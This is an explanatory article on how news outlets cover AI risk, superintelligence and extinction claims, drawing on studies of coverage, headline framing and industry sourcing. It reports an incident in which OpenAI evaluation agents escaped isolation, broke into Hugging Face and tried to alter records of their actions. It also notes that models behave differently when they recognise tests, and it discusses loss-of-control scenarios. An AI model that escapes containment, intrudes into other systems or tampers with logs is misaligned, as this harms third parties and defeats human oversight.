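# How the news media cover AI risk and claims about superintelligence

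## The claims journalists must explain, and how a claim becomes news

Newspapers, broadcasters, wire agencies and websites report on the harm artificial intelligence might cause, from faulty software to human extinction. Much of this coverage concerns machines that nobody has built. The people making claims about these risks include the heads of AI companies, scientists inside and outside those companies, campaign groups, and critics who think talk of extinction is a distraction. Reporters have to explain these claims to readers, usually quickly and often without any way to test them.

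### The terms and the argument

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, but people use the word for very different levels of ability. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) described a stage of AI that "outperforms the best human minds". AFP's wire story on the same petition, *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), described AI "capable of outsmarting humans", which chess programs can already do at chess. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, reserves the word for a far more capable system, one that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The paper distinguishes this from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it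 places at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. It also stresses that a superintelligence would still face physical and mathematical limits. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive by a given year means little unless the reporter knows which definition the forecaster is using.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which then do the same. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). The process need not involve one program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more AI involvement in research doesn't prove the process has begun, because the gains from one cycle have to feed the next.

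An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person's extinction probability, often called "p(doom)" in conversation, is their estimate of the chance that AI will kill all or nearly all humans. The route that worries researchers most is loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control".

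The core argument for worry combines these ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent version, and its authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Companies are handing their research over to AI agents, systems that take a series of actions with tools, such as running code, to reach a goal. Once agents match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Those agents would build better agents, which would enlarge the workforce again, and years of progress would take months. Meanwhile, the humans involved would lose the chance and the skill to catch faults. Systems with aims their makers did not intend could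 then corrupt their successors or escape containment, and at the extreme humanity would lose control permanently or die out. A person can accept the early steps, which concern speed, and still reject the later ones, which concern control.

Both halves of the argument are open to doubt. Chan and colleagues themselves list four sources of friction: new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks resist automation, and a training run takes months however clever the researcher. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main limits lie outside the machine. In their view, benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, and institutions, laws and habits slow deployment in ways that better system design cannot overcome. They also judged the field nowhere close to recursive self-improvement; that judgment predates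 the company figures of 2026, but their main argument does not depend on it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes nearly every step of their case, including the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold claims with little support, and many writers who described machines as if they were people. Their search ended in September 2024 and deliberately excluded the blogs and books where much of the debate takes place.

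### Four kinds of claim

The claims that reach reporters are measured results, forecasts, arguments or reports of events. Often a single source contains all four, as the paper by Chan and colleagues does.

Some claims are measured results. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. A reporter needs to know who counted, what they counted, and out of what total. In the same passage, the company says the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That figure is closer to a measure of autonomy, or how much a system does without a person choosing, approving or correcting its steps. Both figures can be right, but a headline saying that AI does 80% of Anthropic's research on its own would be false by the company's own account.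 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a further problem with test scores, which is that models increasingly recognize some tasks as tests and behave differently in them.

Chan and colleagues also cite a forecast that AI will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Nobody can verify that in 2026, but a reporter can ask which trend the forecaster extended, how many years of data support it, what would change the trend, and how accurate the forecaster's earlier dates were. The paper describes such extrapolations as tentative, and a story that omits that word changes the claim.

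Journalists can't confirm an argument by calling the laboratory, so they have to examine its steps. The argument for a feedback loop, for example, depends heavily on one quantity, *r*, the returns to research effort. It expresses whether the supply of research labor grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, keeps its pace at exactly 1, and accelerates above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, drawn from the history of three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the data are limited, the model is simplified, and skeptics reject the assumption that no other bottleneck would appear. Asking critics which step fails is more useful than asking whether they "believe in" an intelligence explosion.

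Some of the claims journalists must explain are about events. OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity evaluations, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Reporters can cover this with ordinary methods, by examining the logs and the agents' instructions, establishing a timeline and getting Hugging Face's account. They must also distinguish a staged test, in which researchers build a situation to see whether a model will misbehave, from an incident, which is an unintended action or harm outside such a test that affects real people or systems. The Hugging Face case began in an evaluation, but it counts as an incident because the agents broke into another company. Chan and colleagues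 follow their account of the case by saying that more capable systems might form persistent networks that act against human interests. This is a conjecture, and a story that doesn't separate it from the break-in makes it seem equally well established.

### From claim to story

Most AI stories start with an announcement. Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* describes the usual sequence, in which a company releases a model or researchers publish a study, and a wave of coverage follows. Leaks and resignations, such as the one at Anthropic in September 2026, also set off coverage. Which stories editors choose depends heavily on how new they are and on what other outlets are running. Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, told the outlet that even a day's delay can be enough to get a story dropped. Charlie Warzel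 of *The Atlantic* described a "swarming effect", in which journalists see a subject fill their social media feeds and conclude that the whole world is discussing it.

The easiest people to quote are those who made the claim, and they often have a stake in the product or project under discussion. Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, has noticed a tendency to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, objects that outlets keep turning to figures such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and thinks many journalists know little of the worldview behind these figures. The standard remedy is to add an opposing voice, but this risks false balance, which means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion is not equally divided. False balance is hard to judge here because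 *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found researchers divided on the risks, timing and possibility of an intelligence explosion. A reporter who quotes one person from each camp may be distorting the field or representing it fairly.

A headline can change a claim considerably. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had a bolder headline, in which top AI scientists warned of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". This turned a ranking of priorities into a comparison of sizes before any journalist reported it. In *The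 New York Times*, Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) said in its first sentence that AI "might one day pose" an existential threat, but the headline left out "might". The German broadcaster DW named only executives in the headline of *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), though the story opened with researchers, executives, experts and "other personalities". The three headlines named scientists, industry leaders and executives respectively, and all three groups were among the more than 350 signatories.

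When journalists choose whether to put scientists or executives first, they are framing the story, which means selecting some aspects of a subject and making them prominent so that the story suggests one reading of it. "Scientists warn" suggests that the warning rests on evidence, while "Executives warn" suggests a confession or, to a suspicious reader, a sales pitch.

Wire agencies then spread their wording through the outlets that republish their stories. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and strong public support. AFP's headline and opening sentence described this conditional ban as a call for an "end" to the work. Arab News ran the story under the same headline, *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest*, with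 much the same opening. A reader who saw both versions might have thought two newsrooms had independently described the proposal the same way, when both were using AFP's wording.

Follow-up is the stage journalists skip most often. Porto says they neglect to ask whether the product worked, whether people adopted it, and whether it solved a problem. Answers take months, and by then reporters have moved on to the next release.

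Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which subjects people think are important, whatever they conclude about them. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in September 2023. Her speech proves that the warning had reached the top of European politics, but not that news coverage took it there. To describe the coverage itself, researchers use content analysis, in which they code a sample of articles by fixed rules and count the features they find. One feature they try to count is hype, which usually means extravagant expectations of what a technology will achieve. Some researchers also include extravagant fears, and Bareis and colleagues argue that doomsday scenarios resemble hype in their drama and in the media attention they attract. Hype in the same year's coverage could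 therefore fall under the first definition and rise under the second.

### From the perceptron to 2026

In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, presented the perceptron, a network of simple units that learns to sort images by adjusting its connections. A *New York Times* headline on July 13, recalled in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, read "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". A Tulsa paper's headline referred to a "Frankenstein Monster". The purpose-built machine did not yet exist. The Office of Naval Research, which was funding the work, reported in its *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) that a pilot model was about a year from completion and that the results came from simulations on an ordinary IBM computer.

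Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". His complaint was only partly justified. He listed the press second among the reasons other scientists had turned against the perceptron, after the lack of mathematical rigor in the early reports, and the large claims began with the Navy and Rosenblatt himself. The Navy's newsletter declared the concept "successfully demonstrated and proven". In his laboratory's own magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) promised a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". Footage from the mid-1960s, however, shows a researcher training the perceptron by hand, with a switch marked "wrong / right", after it had misclassified George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* also attributes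 to Rosenblatt the remark that such brains could be conscious of their own existence.

Disappointment followed, and for years programs built on hand-written rules looked more promising. Neural networks came back in the late 1980s, when they were used to read ZIP codes for the US Postal Service, and took off once researchers had graphics chips and large amounts of text and images from the internet. The reporters of 1958 were badly wrong about the machine, but sixty years of later work made their view of the method look more reasonable. People who concluded from the early disappointment that the method had failed for good were also wrong.

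OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and in 2023 AI received more coverage than other big technology stories such as cryptocurrency. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training, two months before the extinction statement. Simon, writing that year, saw a cycle that began with wild promises, split into utopian and dystopian stories, and became more nuanced months later.

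By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code inside the companies that build them, and Chan and colleagues took seriously the possibility that AI research would be fully automated within a few years. The dispute over coverage had also sharpened. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of spending weeks falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption hides data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the industry had imposed. Reporters can fairly raise the industry's motives, but those motives cannot settle whether the argument about extinction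 risk is sound, and Hinton and Bengio, who make the same argument, work at universities and research institutes. Simon complains partly that journalists underestimate what the technology already does and will do. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a column in *The Irish Times*, found the coverage "uncomfortably short on answers".

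## How news outlets frame AI: what studies of coverage find

Examples of news stories that exaggerate or underestimate AI are easy to find. Content analysis can show which examples are typical, and its findings are less dramatic than critics' claims. Coverage was mostly favorable before ChatGPT. Warnings then became more common, but extinction has taken up a fairly small share even of the stories about harm.

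### How a content analysis works

Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, studied how Danish media covered AI in Danish companies during 2025. They searched a press archive for articles that had "AI" or "artificial intelligence" near the top, a word for business, and some sign that the story concerned Denmark. The search returned 1,203 articles. They dropped 14 that were behind a paywall and read the other 1,189. About half of these (608) were irrelevant and 83 were duplicates, which left 498. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, kept a smaller share. They started with 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence", including false matches such as "Air India", and kept 8,924.

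Coders then need a codebook, meaning written rules for what each label covers. The Danish team gave each article one main theme and judged from the headline and subheading alone whether the article was positive, neutral or negative about AI. Judging tone this way is quick and fairly consistent, but an article with a cheerful headline and a skeptical second half counts as positive.

To test the coding rules, two or more people code the same articles separately and compare results. Simple percentage agreement overstates their consistency, because coders who guess will agree some of the time. Most researchers therefore use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) report scores mostly above 0.80 for their student coders and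 call that high. A high alpha shows that coders applied the rules in the same way, but the rules themselves may still be poor.

Larger studies use software to code articles because there are too many to read. Older programs count words from a list, while newer studies use a language model to answer questions about the text. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. Two of them labeled 1,060 short summaries of AI harms by hand, with an agreement score (alpha) of 0.97. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the same summaries and compared its labels with theirs.

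That comparison uses recall, the share of true cases that the model finds, and precision, the share of its finds that are correct. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). GPT-4o's F1 score averaged only 0.60 across the categories, so the researchers kept just those where its recall reached 70%. In some of these, precision was still only in the low to mid 60s.

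Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 summaries concern privacy. With a recall of 0.70, the model finds 70 of them. With a precision of 0.65, it flags about 108 summaries in all, 38 of them wrongly. The total is close to the true 100, even though more than a third of the flagged summaries don't belong there. Totals from such a study can be roughly right when the individual labels are not, but only if the misses and false alarms happen to balance.

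Allaham and his co-authors had web addresses for 163,314 articles but could retrieve the text of only 42,853, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. Their figures therefore describe free news sites better than subscription newspapers.

### Before ChatGPT

Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors published the broadest summary of the early research in 2023, a review of 30 studies. They found a strong increase in the volume of reporting on AI and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Given the review's date, the studies in it can have covered very little of what reporters wrote after ChatGPT's release. *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, from the German internet research institute CAIS (no relation to the Center for AI Safety), reached much the same conclusion. It describes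 AI as a niche subject until the mid-2010s, followed by a steep rise in attention and a mostly optimistic tone.

Reviews like these can describe the same study quite differently. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analyzed AI coverage in *The New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. CAIS lists their work among the studies that found an optimistic tone. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites it as evidence of a shift from optimism toward criticism. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) says it found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for healthcare. These summaries can be reconciled, since hope and worry can both grow while hope remains more common.

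Before co-writing *Disappointment or hype?*, Dennis Nguyen worked with Erik Hekman on a larger sample of English-language coverage, made up of 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. A program used the articles' most characteristic words to sort them into 14 groups, with subjects such as finance, healthcare, weapons and competition with China. It also searched for terms linked to four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, and false information. Slightly more than half of the articles mentioned at least one of these risks, most often bias. The number of articles in the group about governing AI grew from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. The tone became more critical over the decade, and the two newspapers were a little more negative than the two technology outlets.

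Yet Vicsek and colleagues cite this work as evidence that English-language media presented AI mainly through its benefits before ChatGPT. Both descriptions can be true, because a story praising a hospital's diagnostic software may mention privacy in one sentence, and a program searching for risk terms will count it. Nguyen and Hekman's list of four risks also omits extinction and loss of control, so their figures can't show how often reporters raised either.

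### More warnings, and a sense of inevitability

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that language of warning took up a much larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT's release. The paper uses frame semantics, a method that links words to the kind of situation they evoke. The word "risk", for example, evokes a risky situation, which may or may not include someone who could be harmed. References to a risky situation grew more than references to somebody or something at risk. Reporters were writing more about "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without explaining what the danger was or who faced it.

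I think this is the most useful finding for reporters from the early ChatGPT period, because it describes a fault that both camps should dislike.

A vague mention of danger is no use to people who take extinction seriously, and it gives people who think the fear is overblown no claim to answer.

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. About three-quarters of that period fell before ChatGPT's release. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they rejected the idea that journalists had simply hyped AI. They found fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also uncertainty, conflict between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and frequent comparisons with nuclear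 weapons or climate change. All three papers conveyed what the researchers call "open-ended technological inevitability", meaning that reporters treated AI's impact as certain and left open only what form it would take.

An article can criticize AI in every paragraph and still assume that nobody could refuse it. Researchers who sort stories into positive and negative will miss this assumption. Magalhães says the finding "doesn't exactly let journalists off the hook", because presenting AI as unavoidable served the interests of big technology companies. He thinks newspapers should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance.

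Reporters could defend stories about the spread of AI as accurate, and the Danish evidence partly supports both them and their critics. Eurostat figures cited by Vestergaard and colleagues show that 42% of Danish companies used AI in 2025, among the highest shares in Europe. But stories about companies that used little or no AI were rare and often framed negatively, so readers of the Danish business press would have had trouble learning that most companies still did not use it.

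Researchers can also disagree about the same newspaper. *Journalistic Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 104 articles in *Folha* and its rival *O Globo*, found the coverage superficial, with little diversity of opinion, but Magalhães and Smit saw tension and struggle in *Folha*. The two teams used different samples and asked different questions, and a newspaper can report plenty of conflict while quoting a narrow range of people.

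### Where extinction ranks

Allaham and his co-authors come closest to measuring how much attention existential risk gets. The articles they studied, all in English, date from January 2022 to October 2024, so most of the period follows ChatGPT's release. They used GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described some effect of AI, then to summarize every harm in them. It found 47,731 harms in 16,312 articles from 27 countries. The table gives the share of those articles that mentioned each kind of harm. One article can appear in several rows.

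| Kind of harm | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images made without consent | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore ranks fifth of six categories. The researchers started with twelve but dropped six that GPT-4o could not identify well enough, so existential risk's rank among all twelve is unknown. Besides extinction, the category includes loss of control leading to war or cyber conflict, and AI systems acting against human interests.

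The 7.2%, roughly 1,180 articles, is a share of the articles that reported a harm. Those 1,180 make up less than 3% of all 42,853 AI articles that the team retrieved. Either figure makes it unlikely that extinction dominated AI news in those years. But a count of articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a brief item on an inside page, and extinction stories may well have been more prominent than their number suggests.

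The count also can't show whether the press gave extinction too much space or too little, because people who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about whether the danger is real. Those who think it is will find 7% alarmingly low for a threat to everyone alive, while those who consider it science fiction will ask why it got nearly four times as much coverage as environmental damage, which is already happening.

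The share of articles that mentioned existential risk varied somewhat by place and politics. It was 9.0% in Europe, about as high in the Middle East, and lowest in Africa. Across all countries, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. Environmental harm appeared more often in left-leaning outlets (2.4%) than in right-leaning ones (0.7%). The researchers took the outlets' political labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets.

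*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, looks more closely at American politics. It covers the same months and collects articles in much the same way, so it is not independent confirmation. Its 12,385 articles reporting harms come from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The study sorts the harms into seven categories from a risk list compiled at MIT. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, with an average F1 of 0.90 on 300 hand-labeled examples.

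Among American outlets, the gaps between left and right were large for some subjects and tiny for others:

| Kind of harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The surprising result in the second row arises because two different kinds of story count as discrimination. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of color, and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of color, and on the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when a facial recognition tool wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. The right-leaning figures are also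 based on a small sample of about 460 articles, or 5.8% of the 7,893 American articles.

In this study, existential risk falls under a broader category, the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, which appeared in 20.0% of the American articles. Within that category, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about unreliable products, such as chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about AI wiping out humanity or escaping control. The 20% is therefore larger than the share of American coverage devoted to catastrophe.

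### Worry about AI, or a gloomy press?

Piper and Pearman tried to determine whether negative stories about AI reflect a view of AI or just the way a newspaper writes about everything. They used articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, wrote a one-sentence moral for each story and reduced it to keywords. North American stories leaned toward skepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, while stories from the other regions leaned more toward progress, prosperity and cooperation.

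The researchers then added 4,000 comparison articles, which mentioned AI or matched the search by accident but were mainly about something else. In North America, an AI story had an estimated 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% elsewhere. But the chance was 40.8% for the North American comparison articles, so the press there was less negative about AI than about other subjects. Without the comparison articles, North America's higher figure for AI stories would have looked like special hostility to AI.

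North American AI stories were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative the stories were, the gap shrank to 5.0 points, and they conclude that general negativity accounts for most of the difference. That probably overstates its role a little. A story whose moral is "be careful" will tend to read as negative because of that moral, so the adjustment may remove some of the caution they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that their data can't establish causation. The comparison with other subjects is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on the adjustment.

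Coverage can be habitually optimistic as well as gloomy. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found national pride and optimism throughout, and almost no discussion of risk. This does not show that Chinese journalists or readers see no risks.

### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

Most of the studies above stop in 2024 or earlier because academic publishing is slow, but the Danish study covers 2025. Of its 498 articles from that year, 47% were positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. A third were mainly about company strategy and positioning. Trade publications were more positive, while national news media wrote more about employees and regulation. The sample contains only stories about Danish companies, so it is weak evidence of how Danish media covered superintelligence.

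The largest count for 2026 comes from CARMA, which sells media monitoring and measurement to communications departments. Its clients want to know how to present AI well, and the summary of its report ends with advice for public relations staff. The report, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), covers 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 major outlets in 45 markets. Positive stories made up 47%, down from 57% in 2025, and negative stories rose from 13% to 28%. Criticism centered on cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits, jobs and military use. These more immediate threats overtook loss of human oversight, the leading risk in the 2025 coverage. CARMA also tracked 16 recurring storylines, and the top four were productivity, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and an arms race. "AI as an existential threat" was among the 16 but not the top four.

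The direction of the change is plausible, given that those six months included a war between the United States and Iran and a public fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but its size is less certain. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* gives the 2025 sample as 12,000 articles from 37 markets, so the company compared a full year with half a year and added eight markets in between. It also found that positive coverage in 2025 spiked around product launches, conferences and investment announcements, so the choice of months can affect the average. The 2026 report also contains inconsistent figures. Its summary says public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30%, while a later page says it rose from 28% to 33%. It is reasonable to conclude that coverage became more critical in early 2026 while staying more positive than negative, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

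### Why some studies find hype and others find caution

Part of the disagreement is about the word "hype". Vicsek and colleagues require both extravagant promises and rising media attention. Nkoala and colleagues (2026), in *AI hype through an African lens*, focus on coverage that inflates AI's abilities and potential beyond current realities. Researchers who also count extravagant fears would call a 2023 story comparing AI with nuclear weapons hype, but Vicsek and her colleagues would not.

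Any definition that refers to current realities is also hard to apply because those realities change. An article from early 2022 predicting that AI would soon write most of a technology company's code would have looked like hype, but by May 2026 AI was writing most of Anthropic's code. Conversely, an article that seemed sober can prove credulous when a promised product never arrives. Researchers classifying articles can only judge them by what was known at a particular date, and they should state that date.

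Much of the remaining difference between studies comes from when the coverage was published and which outlets were sampled. The optimistic findings in the Brause review and the CAIS factsheet come almost entirely from before ChatGPT, as do Nguyen and Hekman's. Warnings became more common afterward, and the Brause review does not cover the press in 2026. Business and trade publications also tend to cover AI more favorably than general newspapers, so a study's results depend partly on its mix of outlets.

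Finally, the studies differ in how much of each article the researchers read. Vicsek and colleagues note that coverage grew so much after ChatGPT that most researchers turned to headlines or parts of articles. Some of these studies found more emphasis on risk, while one found that positive coverage still dominated. In Britain, Brennen and co-authors reported in 2018 that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security while left-leaning ones stressed ethics. Roe and Perkins later examined only headlines and found no strong polarization. The press may have changed in between, or the political differences may have been in the body of the articles, which a study of headlines would miss. Headlines can also make stronger claims than their articles, as *The New York Times*'s headline on the 2023 extinction statement did, so a researcher looking for hedged claims may classify a story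 differently depending on how much of it they read.

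## Why executives are quoted so often, and what that does to a story

The outlets a study includes and the people those outlets quote both affect how favorable AI coverage looks. Many of the people quoted are executives, or researchers with their own products to promote. Stories that quote only these people are far more favorable than the rest, although it is hard to prove that the quotes are the cause.

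### Why reporters call the company

Companies hold most of the information. Anyone can test a released product, but usually only a laboratory's own staff can see what its unreleased models do or how much AI has sped up their research. Even invited inspectors face limits, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did in October 2026 when it got close access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was accelerating the company's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and used it to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding details that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them rested on missing evidence. Few newspaper reporters get that much access, so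 an interview with the chief executive may be their only source of new information.

Quoting executives also saves reporters time. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* draws on interviews with British technology journalists about how they choose sources. Finding a new source takes time and may not produce a usable quote, so reporters go back to people who have given them one before. One journalist said that broadcasters who find someone with "a plausible manner" may stick with that person for too long. Some journalists denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Some also reused quotes from other outlets' articles, so a single interview can supply quotes for many stories.

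Editors have a reason to print predictions by the head of a large AI company, because they can affect investment and legislation whether or not they are correct. Famous names also attract readers. Several of the journalists the institute interviewed had traffic targets, which pushed them toward subjects and people they knew would attract readers.

Companies also decide which reporters get an interview, an early copy of a model or a call back before deadline, and they can stop granting these favors. It is hard to measure how much this softens coverage, because reporters seldom say which questions they left out.

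Finally, quoting an executive takes little work. If a reporter transcribes the quote correctly, the story is accurate about what the executive said, even when the executive is wrong. Checking the claim takes far more work. *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, Loewinger's 2024 radio report for WNYC's *On the Media*, gives the example of the claim that OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. OpenAI had compared its model with people who took the February exam, who fail more often than those who take it in July. About a year after the claim, an MIT researcher's paper put the model at the 48th percentile against a different comparison group.

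Outlets rarely go back to check a prediction, and sometimes they publish an old one again as if it were new. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the *Financial Times* that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers. In May, three months into that period, the business and technology press ran the prediction again, as Michael Davis, a research fellow in law, complained in a column for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Counted from the interview, the prediction should come true between February and August 2027, but a story that repeats "12 to 18 months" without giving the original date makes the deadline seem later.

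Davis also looked at the tasks Suleyman had described, which were mostly routine computer work, such as writing documents, filling in spreadsheets and looking things up. In medicine, Suleyman expected AI to read a patient's whole record and usually reach the right diagnosis, leaving doctors to concentrate on patient care. These predictions are about the tasks software can do, but a headline about the end of white-collar jobs also requires a claim about what employers will decide, which the quote doesn't include.

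### How much of the coverage comes from industry

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study by Brennen and co-authors, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles followed industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of the unique sources came from industry, more than from any other group and almost twice as many as from academia. Rasmus Nielsen, the institute's director, gives these figures in a later review for the institute. He also describes a Canadian study in which AI appeared more often as business news than as science news, with very few critical voices.

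Academics quoted in stories about AI may also have ties to the industry. For its factsheet on academic sources, the Reuters Institute searched articles published in 114 news outlets up to September 2019 for the names of the 150 most cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. About 16% of these scholars had an industry affiliation, and they received 64.8% of all the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. Ten people in each country accounted for at least 70% of that country's mentions, while more than half of the scholars had none. The institute found no detectable relation between how often other researchers cited a scholar and how often the press mentioned them.

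According to the factsheet, large companies employ press officers who help get their researchers into the news. They also hire academics who are already prominent, so for some of these people, the industry job may not be what made them well known.

In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) examined a sample of AI articles that *The New York Times* published from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organizations. Barakat also found that various articles called people from the industry "AI experts", while one called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

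Barakat doesn't report how many stories were in the sample, and three months is a short period. Quoting an executive about his own company is also different from quoting him as an authority on AI in general. A reporter covering a lawsuit against a technology company has to ask the company for comment, and a figure like 67% includes such routine quotes. Even so, the finding fits the older British findings, and CARMA found that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in the coverage it monitored.

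Nielsen reports that many computer scientists and technologists complain in private about relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with "killer robots". They could still be right even though the press relies heavily on industry sources, because executives can be the source of an alarming story as easily as a flattering one. Some executives, for example, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

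### What changes when only the developer speaks

Counting sources doesn't show how they affect a story. To study this, Vicsek and colleagues checked whether articles cited invested sources, meaning people with a stake in the AI product or project under discussion. Their 208 articles came from *The Wall Street Journal* (100), *The New York Times* (60) and *The Washington Post* (48), and were published between July 2021 and June 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Coders recorded whether each article gave more prominence to AI's benefits or to its costs, which included risks, failures and difficulties of every kind.

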